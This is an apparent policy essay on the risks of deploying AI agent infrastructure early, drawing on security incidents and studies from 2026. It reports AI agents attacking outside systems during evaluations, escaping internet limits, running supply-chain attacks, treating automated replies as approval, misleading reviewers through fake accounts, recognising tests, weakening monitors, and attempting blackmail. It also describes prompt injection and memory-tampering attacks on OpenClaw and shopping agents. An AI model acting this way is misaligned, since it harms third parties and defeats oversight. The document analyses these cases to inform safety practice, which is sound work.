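A malicious skill can do more damage than many malicious apps because, as Unit 42 explains, it has all the agent's permissions. If the owner has connected email and payment accounts, the skill can use both. Access that an agent never uses is therefore already a problem, because criminals can exploit permissions that a weak agent would never misuse by itself.

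Some owners made matters worse by leaving their OpenClaw control panels open to anyone on the internet. In March 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that hundreds of panels were exposed, along with the keys and tokens inside them, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). Shortly after OpenClaw's release, the security firm Snyk had warned that its access to the owner's computer was "one prompt injection away from disaster". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email. Snyk could see this danger from OpenClaw's design, before people had much experience with the product.

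Many of the other faults were familiar too. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 358 reports about OpenClaw labelled as security-related on the software site GitHub, and kept the 180 that described a concrete concern. The researchers matched these to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types, mostly failures to control access, leaks of sensitive data, injected instructions and unsafe execution of code. They concluded that these were not isolated bugs, because the agent kept failing in similar ways at the boundary between what it should and shouldn't trust. The reports include only problems that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often each fault occurs. But engineers can look for catalogued weaknesses before release.

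Wang and colleagues looked for faults that simulated tests miss. They ran OpenClaw on a small computer with working Gmail and Stripe accounts and tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, such as leaking private data or issuing an unauthorised refund. They tested four models on 88 cases each and repeated the whole test five times. They counted an attack as successful only if there was evidence outside the agent, such as an email that had reached the wrong address.

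The agent carried out the harmful action 25% of the time on average when nobody had tampered with it. When the researchers first altered its stored memories, rules or skills, the rate rose to between 64% and 74%, depending on which they altered. The rate more than tripled even for the most resistant model. A better model can't fully solve this problem, because some skills run as ordinary programs that the model never inspects.

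One defence told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or rules. This cut the share of malicious changes that got through from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the share of legitimate ones from 100% to about 6%. An agent that can't note a customer's new address is much less useful, so many owners would probably switch this defence off. Developers need to know about this trade-off before millions of people depend on the design. The researchers found it using their own accounts, without putting the public at risk.

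### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, went viral in late January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way to read and change its whole database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and 1.5 million authentication tokens that anyone could have used to take over any agent's account. Some conversations included keys to services outside Moltbook.

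Wiz contacted the maintainer at 21:48 on 31 January, and the last of several fixes was in place at 1:00 the next morning. The first fix protected some of the sensitive data but still let strangers edit posts. Thousands of agents read those posts and might have followed any instructions strangers hid in them.

Supporters of early building could point to Moltbook as a success because the site was new, few people depended on it, and its maintainer fixed the problem in just over three hours. But another security researcher found the problem independently, so a criminal might have too. Wiz traced it to a single database setting, a mistake that had little to do with agents and that a routine security review before launch should have caught.

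Moltbook's launch showed more about how people use an agent network. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 people owned them, roughly 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and people could post while posing as agents. Users also let their agents send passwords and keys in messages they assumed were private. These things would have been hard to learn from a test with a hundred well-behaved volunteers.

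### A simulated market

Agent markets are a natural candidate for studying through real-world release because so much depends on how the participants affect one another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, studied them in a simulation instead. Some agents shopped for invented customers, while others represented invented restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents could search, ask questions, make offers and pay. A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer wanted, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price.

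When a perfect search gave each shopping agent the three best matches, the better models came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, longer lists made them choose worse. Going from three results to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% to 65%, depending on the model.

The agents also strongly favored the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and usually ignoring the third almost completely. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that reply first, though in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying a second sooner than from better food or lower prices. Some models were easy to manipulate with false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions, and a few often sent all their payments to the business that had hidden the instructions.

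A simulation can therefore reveal at least some of the faults that arise between agents without harming real customers. In this one, however, neither the agents nor the market could adapt to earlier results. Real businesses would presumably notice that agents take the first offer, and would start sending quick, mediocre ones. The researchers also used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for today's agents.

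### Tests that harmed outsiders

The more serious incidents of 2026 involved stronger agents, mostly in training or evaluation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. By the writer's own tally, the true number is probably over 80. About half reached an outside party. The count comes from a security executive, and nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many test runs went smoothly.

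The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation joined the attack, and that it seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. This shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate without permission. But breaking into systems was part of what the evaluation tested, so the attack isn't proof that agents doing routine office work would do the same.

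Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. TechRadar attributes this partly to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The test machines were connected to the live internet, but the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A malicious software package also ended up on 15 outside systems, one of them at a security vendor. These cases are good evidence that the containment failed, but weaker evidence about whether the models would attack a company they had been told was real.

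OpenAI's agents also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities 84 days later. Other cases in the TechRadar piece involve US State Department forms, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia, and three companies that Google's Gemini breached in May. Several of these cases became known only months later.

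The agents in these incidents reached their victims largely through ordinary parts of the internet, such as web portals and a public collection of software packages. Withholding special payment methods or messaging protocols for agents would probably have prevented few of the incidents, but tighter limits on internet access could have prevented many. The incidents are therefore only indirect evidence about infrastructure built for agents, but they show that strong agents can find and use access nobody meant to give them. That is a reason to worry about the permissions people leave in place elsewhere.

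They also undermine an assumption in Gans's model that makes testing attractive, which is that learning in the lab harms no one outside it. The test harmed the owners of those 15 systems, who had no part in it. If tests of strong agents can damage other people's systems, then waiting for test results also carries risk, and how testing compares with real use depends on how well developers contain their tests.

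OpenAI's improvements to safeguards in one setting did not make another setting safe. In a post of 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its new safeguards since it restored access to a long-running model. About a week before the post, its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two are consistent because the post was about internal use of one model, while the attack came from an evaluation.

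### Pauses and new guidance

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

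Astral Codex Ten's comparison of OpenAI to an oil company now looks somewhat too pessimistic, because OpenAI did stop work it wanted to do. With the shelved release, testing also found a problem before it reached the public. But these decisions were voluntary, and most followed harm or a near miss. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for the world to be able to slow frontier development together when needed, so that safety and society's resilience can keep pace.

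The pauses covered models but not the infrastructure around them. Downloads of MCP's software kits continued to grow through the autumn, so unused access could keep building up while the strongest models were on hold.

Three US agencies also responded. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order requires agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

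The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that could easily have become one. Under the guidance, companies should give agents only the access a task needs, restrict their internet connections to an approved list where possible, and expect them to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Companies should also discard infrastructure after one use where they can, so that a later model can't inherit it as it could a standing permission.

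Several other practices address problems that ordinary software doesn't have. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should check that agents can't interfere with the systems that monitor them, and replay an incident to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that led to it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

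The opinion piece in TechRadar criticises the guidance for overlooking outside victims. The guidance is written mainly for the companies that run the agents, although none of the organisations the writer lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. Under the guidance, a developer revokes the credentials it controls, which leaves the victim to find and cancel the rest. The guidance's list of layers to monitor also omits the identities and access tokens that an agent uses to act inside a customer's systems.

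This criticism is partly right. Under the guidance, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. But the guidance contains no advice for a hospital or shop on how to prepare for an attack by someone else's agent.

The definition of a control incident also excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately sabotaged model, because these count as instructed. This makes sense for studying agents that depart from their instructions on their own, but it excludes much of what went wrong with OpenClaw.

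NIST plans to update its general advice on incident response and write guidance for incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. At the workshop behind these plans, which more than 400 people joined, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

### Which faults needed real use?

The record so far contains fewer faults that only real use could have revealed than supporters of early building might expect.

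| Fault | How it came to light | Could testing have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's open database | Outside researchers looked at the live site | Yes, through a routine review |
| Preference for the first offer | A simulated market | Yes |
| Tampering with OpenClaw's memory, rules and skills | Researchers attacked their own installation | Yes, with real services connected |
| Getting around restrictions during long tasks | Limited internal use at OpenAI | OpenAI's existing tests missed it, but longer ones might have found it |
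| Attacks on outside systems | Training and evaluation | Yes, but outsiders paid for the lesson |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | Scans of the live marketplace | Only partly |
| Open control panels and shared keys | Real owners' mistakes | Only partly |

Better tests, sometimes with real accounts or over longer periods, could have found most of the faults in software and models without a public release. OpenAI's experience is the strongest counterexample, because its evaluations missed what its model did in practice. Even there, limited use under monitoring was enough to reveal the failures, which OpenAI could then turn into tests.

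Releasing agents has revealed the most about how people use and abuse them. Screening marketplaces for malicious skills and giving assistants safer default settings before launch would have prevented some of the harm. But it is hard to predict which tricks criminals will try, how carelessly owners will set up their agents, or what they will let their agents share. Agent infrastructure is especially prone to such surprises because so much of it connects strangers.

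Small trials are a low-risk way to learn about careless owners, but they probably reveal much less about criminals. ClawHub attracted criminals once OpenClaw was popular and had access to people's accounts. A payment network that starts with a €20 limit and a few hundred users may see few serious attempts at fraud because there is little to steal. If it raises the limit to €5,000 after a quiet year, its fraud department may face professional thieves for the first time, with much more money at risk.

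## Do lessons from weaker agents arrive in time and hold for stronger ones?

A quiet year with a €20 limit helps the fraud department only if what it learned is still useful when the limit goes up or a stronger model arrives. People have to find and fix a fault before the stronger model takes over, and the fix has to work on that model too. A lesson may meet only one of these conditions. A bank might notice within a day that its agent misreads handwritten forms, but that lesson is no use for a successor that reads them perfectly. Or it might realise after a year that agents should never have had permanent passwords. That lesson would apply to the next model too, but by then several models may have used the passwords.

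### How long people take to learn from a fault

After something goes wrong, somebody has to notice and tell the people affected, somebody has to work out a repair, and everyone at risk has to adopt it. Any of these stages can delay the ones after it.

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone suspicious near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The fix then took little time. Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. Because it ran the test itself, nobody else had to adopt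 the changes.

Disclosure was also slow in other cases from 2026. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about the Medicare breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. These figures cover different stages, so they can't be averaged, but the developer did not warn the affected organisation within two months in any of the three cases.

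Evidence can be lost during delays this long. According to TechRadar's opinion piece, organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. With that retention period, the Australian agency would have had six days left to save its records from the day of the breach, and the companies that Gemini breached would already have lost theirs.

The fastest case is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. CyberScoop reports that on 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI published a report a week later. But its list of publications shows that it described its security changes only on 1 October, 65 days after it noticed the problem, and said that work remained. On 23 October, after 87 days, it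 published its analysis of why one of the models had behaved this way.

AISI had also known about the underlying problem beforehand. On 21 July it reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model for such work, tried this in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A week later AISI found that its own agents had cheated this way on the open internet. AISI had given them internet access on purpose and switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks, which is why the programmer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising. A week is very little time to redesign a test, but the case shows that people must act on a known fault before the knowledge protects anyone.

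These cases may make learning look slower than it will be in future. Anthropic found some of its incidents by going back through old records, and a company that has cleared such a backlog may notice the next incident sooner. But the list leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, and those may have the longest delays.

### How long a model lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines over 50 benchmarks into an index of general capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led the index, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Anthropic's 72 days are therefore about 1.5 times the median lead, OpenAI's 84 days about 1.7 times, and Google's four months nearly 2.5 times.

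A change of leader is only a rough proxy for companies replacing their agents. A company that uses Claude doesn't switch whenever OpenAI takes the lead. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change, even one too small to be statistically meaningful.

Release dates within one product line are closer to what a customer experiences. Epoch's data include five main GPT models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and six Claude Opus models, from May 2025 to May 2026. The GPT count excludes smaller, specialised and premium versions. The nine gaps between successive models in each line range from 28 to 111 days, with a median of 73.

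Some users change models even more slowly than this suggests. The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. If Anthropic still uses an old model for routine work, many of its customers probably do too.

Suppose a company replaces its model every T days, a fault appears at a random moment in that period, and people need D days to complete some stage of learning from it. The probability that they finish before the next model arrives is 1 − D/T, or zero if D is longer than T.

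| Delay | New model every 49 days | Every 73 days | Every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (AISI, from noticing to a public report) | 86% | 90% | 96% |
| 65 days (AISI, from noticing to describing its security changes) | 0% | 11% | 64% |
| 72 days (Anthropic, from the false tip to noticing it) | 0% | 1% | 60% |
| 84 days (OpenAI, from the breach to telling Australia) | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| 120 days (Google, from the breach to confirming it) | 0% | 0% | 33% |

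These percentages are generous because each delay covers only part of the process. If a payment protocol had a flaw, for instance, developers would also have to write a fix, and thousands of shops would have to install it.

The table also shows that the result depends on how often the customer changes models. With an 84-day delay, a company that always uses the newest model would almost never learn in time, whereas one that changes models twice a year would do so about half the time. So a company can pass the speed test more often by changing models less often, without detecting anything faster, provided its vendor lets it keep the old model.

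### The same scenarios with three models

The best recent evidence on whether lessons transfer is an experiment by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The AISI researchers put three OpenAI models into similar simulated situations. Each model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise and usually began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Internet access seemed to be on by accident. The researchers tested whether the model would leave the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install.

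Other language models simulated the whole environment, including the software maintainers, so the agents couldn't reach any real system. The researchers ran each of 100 computer-written scenarios five times. They switched off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks so they could see what the models would do without them.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Using Sol's rate to predict Astra's would have underestimated it by a factor of almost five.

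But Sol would at least have shown that the fault existed. If each run is independent, ten runs with Sol have a 48% chance of revealing at least one attack, and 50 runs have a 96% chance. With GPT-5.5 the chance was apparently close to zero, however many runs the researchers did. In the earlier example of a weak agent that gives only partial warning, a successor that could do nine times as much damage as good was acceptable only if the weak agent revealed at least 81% of the harms that matter. By that standard, Sol was a useful warning about this harm and GPT-5.5 was useless. Even the tests on Sol would have worked only if somebody had already thought to look for supply-chain attacks.

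The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, which weakens the comparison. They also chose ten of the 100 scenarios because Astra had shown the behaviour most often in them, which biases the comparison against Astra. That bias could account for at most 10 of the 23 percentage points between Astra and Sol, even if Astra had attacked in every run of those ten scenarios and Sol in none.

Souly and colleagues think the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated, and they believe this may have driven some of its behaviour. An agent that thinks nobody is real might attack more freely than it would in the real world.

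The rates also reflect both willingness to misbehave and skill. Many runs ended when the model couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out, or couldn't get a disposable email address. So a weaker model might have a low rate partly because it gets stuck. A stronger successor that inherits its access may do more harm because it gets further, even if it is no more inclined to misbehave.

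### A harmless default that became a permission

A system that works well with one model can fail with the next, as one detail of the experiment shows. Nobody was there to answer the agents' questions, so the software automatically told them to proceed using their best judgement, a standard message in tests of this kind. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so with them the message couldn't be mistaken for approval.

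In the ten scenarios that brought out the behaviour most, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the automatic message as approval, sometimes even after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

People normally want an agent to ask for permission, so in this respect Astra looks like an improvement. The problem came from combining this more cautious habit with an old default reply. Testers could have used that reply with Sol for years without discovering the fault. A similar default in a company's approval system might also go unnoticed until the vendor changes the model.

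When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. An explicit rule is an easy lesson to apply and seems worth keeping, but with unsanctioned actions still occurring in 8% of runs, it isn't a substitute for cutting off the internet connection.

### Two tests with opposite results

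OpenAI says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assignment when the task is very difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards and Astra 0.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Both tests were inspired by agents that had left their assigned targets in real evaluations, yet the same two models rank in opposite order on them. OpenAI's training may have removed the failure it already knew about, while AISI's scenarios brought out a related one. If so, the lesson from Sol did carry over to Astra, but too narrowly to prevent the related failure. The difference could also come from details of the simulations, and nobody has published a comparison that would settle it.

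A perfect score can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted blackmail in tests where Claude Opus 4 had done so in up to 96% of cases. But when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it declined to report the model's full results on an expanded version of these tests, because the model had often recognised them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it didn't trust the results to be "representative of behavior in the real extreme situations".

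Haiku 4.5 then sent the false murder tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports, from the company's account, that Anthropic's instructions banned logins, purchases, new accounts, the use of personal data and anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip doesn't contradict the score, because filling in a form is very different from blackmail. A good result on one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence of how even the same model will behave on another.

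Developers' broader safety judgements also go out of date. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

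Little systematic research examines how well safety findings about one model predict those about its successor. Existing comparisons suggest that the type of failure carries over more reliably than its frequency, but they cover only a few models from two companies.

### Which lessons outlast the model

A safeguard is likely to outlast a model if it doesn't depend on what the agent is unable or unwilling to do.

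| Lesson or safeguard | What it depends on | When a stronger model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire after the task | The service rejects old credentials | Still works, unless the agent can obtain new ones |
| Records kept by the system the agent acts on | The agent can't edit them | Still works, unless the agent breaks into that system |
| Knowledge of how owners and criminals behave | People's habits | Changes slowly |
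| A rule in the agent's instructions | The model follows it | Needs a new test |
| A person who reviews the agent's work | The agent can't mislead the reviewer | Probably gets weaker |
| A puzzle that keeps software out | The agent can't solve it | Fails sooner or later |
| A measured failure rate | The behaviour of one model | Has to be measured again |
| Trust earned through a good record | The behaviour of one model | Has to be earned again |

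Expiring credentials keep working as agents get stronger because the service only has to check the date, which doesn't depend on the agent's abilities. Separately kept records hold up in a similar way. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen uses the Medicare case to argue that governments need to hold their own records rather than rely on an account from the vendor whose agent was involved. McMullen's company sells control systems for agents, but the argument is sound regardless. TechRadar's writer adds that agents have weakened their own monitors before, so an agent's account of what it did should be checked against the other system's log.

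Human review is less likely to hold up against stronger agents than it seems. In AISI's simulation, Astra posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and in some submissions it disguised the malicious code with a misleading explanation. A reviewer who has learned to spot a weak agent's clumsy tricks may be overconfident when dealing with an agent that argues well.

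### The reply from people who want to build early

Supporters of early building can answer that without weak agents there would be no detection systems to speed up. For example, after agents attacked real targets in the summer of 2026, AISI turned the incident into test scenarios and used them on Astra before the model's public release. AISI said that information from prior incidents is a valuable tool for assessing models, although it called spotting failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

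An earlier case also supports them. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent for faults. The team found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but when combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, they produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. This combination would have been hard to find without a working agent product, and the software flaws would have been just as exploitable with a stronger agent.

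Some safeguards have also improved from one generation to the next. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours with a later model, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable in some way.

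Lessons also transfer more easily when models improve in small steps, as they often do on Epoch's index. GPT-5.4 scored about two and a half points higher than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by about the same amount. A safeguard that works on one of these models has a reasonable chance of working on the next.

But a small gain on an index can correspond to a large improvement in completing long plans, as in the ten-step example. With 50 steps, going from 95% to 99% reliability per step raises the chance of completing the plan from 8% to 61%.

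Something like this may have happened between Sol and Astra. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed in every attempt and Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The test favoured the attacker, since no security staff were watching and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, but both models had the same task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a smaller jump in attacks on real, off-the-shelf software, where success on easy tasks rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra.

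The small-steps argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary work than for long attacks. A company can watch its agent's error rate on invoices fall gradually over several models, but a year without incidents doesn't show how close the agent is to completing an attack that has always failed partway through.

The lessons that last longest are mostly ones that security engineers already knew, so organisations didn't need experience with weak agents to learn them. This also weakens the case for building early in order to learn. After Astra's success, the NCSC advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, protect administrators' accounts and repair vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn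 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

But they may need some experience of agents before they act on it. Even AISI, whose job is to anticipate such failures, announced tighter security for its tests only after its own agents had targeted real people.

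## Can agent infrastructure be corrected or withdrawn once people depend on it?

If organisations act on a known risk only after something has gone wrong, as AISI did, it matters a lot whether they can still change what they have built. In Gans's model, this difference alone can change the result from adopting AI everywhere to not adopting it at all. Two people who agree on how dangerous agents are can therefore still disagree about building early if only one of them expects to be able to undo it.

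Correcting or withdrawing agent infrastructure can mean cancelling one agent's permission, changing a protocol that many organisations share, or ending a practice that businesses rely on. These take such different amounts of time that it is misleading to call the infrastructure as a whole reversible or irreversible.

### From a cancelled key to an abandoned practice

A single permission is the easiest part of agent infrastructure to withdraw, because the account owner or the service can usually cancel it in seconds. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can shop, send email and book travel. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users can disconnect it from a service whenever they want. Muse can also pay with a card number that works only once, so there is nothing to cancel after the purchase.

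Cancelling doesn't always work at once, though. To save time, some services check only an access token's signature and expiry date, not whether the owner has cancelled it, so the token may keep working until it expires. An agent may also have passed part of its authority to other agents. The owner then has to cancel those agents' tokens too, and can't cancel any keys they have forgotten about.

The maintainers of a shared protocol can publish a new version within months, but each organisation that uses the protocol decides when to upgrade. Most services accept both versions for a while, because refusing the old one would cut off customers who haven't upgraded. Attackers can keep using the old version as long as services accept it.

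A practice is even harder to withdraw, because there may be nobody with the power to end it. In 2009 the UK's Payments Council, an industry body, set 2018 as the date for closing the country's cheque-clearing system. Most people had little use for cheques by then, but charities, small businesses and many older people still relied on them, and the council dropped the plan in 2011. The building-supplies company has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its two clerks have moved to other jobs.

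| What people want to undo | Who can do it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's permission | The account owner or the service | Usually seconds to hours, once they know about it |
| A shared protocol | Maintainers publish the change, and each organisation installs it | Months to publish, often years to spread |
| A practice that businesses rely on | Usually nobody alone, though a regulator or a dominant company can sometimes force it | Years, if it succeeds |

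### Security that arrived decades late

Engineers have had to add security to widely used infrastructure before. The 1982 email standard lets a sender put any address in the "from" line. This was reasonable for a network of a few hundred computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories, but it later let criminals send emails that appeared to come from their victims' banks.

The repair came in three standards, introduced 24 to 30 years after email took its modern form. A 2006 standard called SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, list the servers that may send its email. DKIM, from 2007, adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC, which a group of large email companies and senders introduced in 2012, lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks.

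Adoption took even longer. EasyDMARC, a company that sells email security, found in 2025 that about 48% of 1.8 million leading domains had a DMARC record, up from 27% in 2023. Fewer than 8% used the strictest setting, which asks receivers to reject failed messages. The main push came from mailbox providers. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Marketing companies that had ignored the standards for a decade had to adopt them or lose access to their customers' inboxes. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% in the first year of its requirement.

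Internet routing has a similar history. The internet's tens of thousands of separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, first published in 1989, to announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. The original design had no way to check these announcements. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route, which spread to other countries and cut off much of the world from YouTube for about two hours.

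The registries that hand out internet addresses began offering a repair widely in 2011, and engineers published its main standards in 2012. An address holder publishes a signed record of which network may announce its addresses, and other networks can discard announcements that contradict it. By May 2024, 35 years after the original protocol, these records covered just over half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still very common kind of internet address, according to NIST's monitoring. Free tools from the registries helped adoption, as did AT&T and other large carriers, which began rejecting routes that contradict the records around 2019.

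The repair is also incomplete. It checks the network listed as a route's starting point but not the rest of the path, and hardly anyone uses a 2017 standard that would check the whole path. The repair has created a new point of attack too. In January 2024, someone got into Orange Spain's registry account and changed its records so that other networks rejected its genuine routes. Many customers lost internet access for several hours.

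### Does the comparison fit agents?

Both repairs were slow partly because the people who paid for them didn't get all of the benefit. A network that checks routes mostly protects other people's addresses, and a company that publishes a record gains nothing until other networks check it. Suppose 5% of routes have records and 5% of networks check them. If the two are independent, only 0.25% of the pairings between a route and a network are protected. At 50% each, 25% are protected. The first adopters therefore had little reason to start, although this calculation understates the effect of large carriers, which also protect their customers.

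The same problem could arise with agent identity. An airline gains little from checking agents' credentials if few agents carry them, and a developer gains little from adding credentials if few airlines check them. Airlines, banks and shops are also numerous and independent, much like the networks that had to install the routing repair.

But a few companies run many of the most popular agents and can update them centrally. Muse runs in the cloud, so Meta could add a credential to every copy without asking users to install anything. Suppose three companies run 80% of the agents that visit an airline's website, and all three add credentials. The first airline to check those credentials would immediately recognise 80% of its agent visitors. Early adopters of the routing repair had no comparable reward. When people install agents themselves, such as OpenClaw, every owner has to install the change,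 as owners of email servers do.

The maintainers of agent protocols have also made corrections much faster than their predecessors did. In June 2025, MCP's maintainers revised its three-month-old authorisation system. The revision required applications to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another. They also removed an equally new feature for bundling requests. Further versions followed in November 2025 and July 2026, making five in the protocol's first 20 months.

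This is good evidence that the people in charge of a young protocol can admit mistakes and change it. It is weaker evidence that flawed versions fall out of use, because companies can keep running old servers after a new version comes out, and download counts don't measure how many do. Changes may also become harder as more businesses depend on MCP.

### Amazon blocks Muse

A company's ability to update all its agents at once is useful only if the company is willing to use it. A dispute between Amazon and Meta in autumn 2026 showed why a company might be unwilling.

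Meta released its AI agent Muse in the United States on 8 September. Muse connects through a service's programming interface if there is one and otherwise uses a web browser, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). Amazon bars other companies' automated tools from shopping in its store, so it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the night of 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

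Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials". Amazon also objected that an undisclosed third party could browse customers' account pages and order histories. It thinks apps that buy things for people should let each shop decide whether to take part, as food delivery apps usually do with restaurants.

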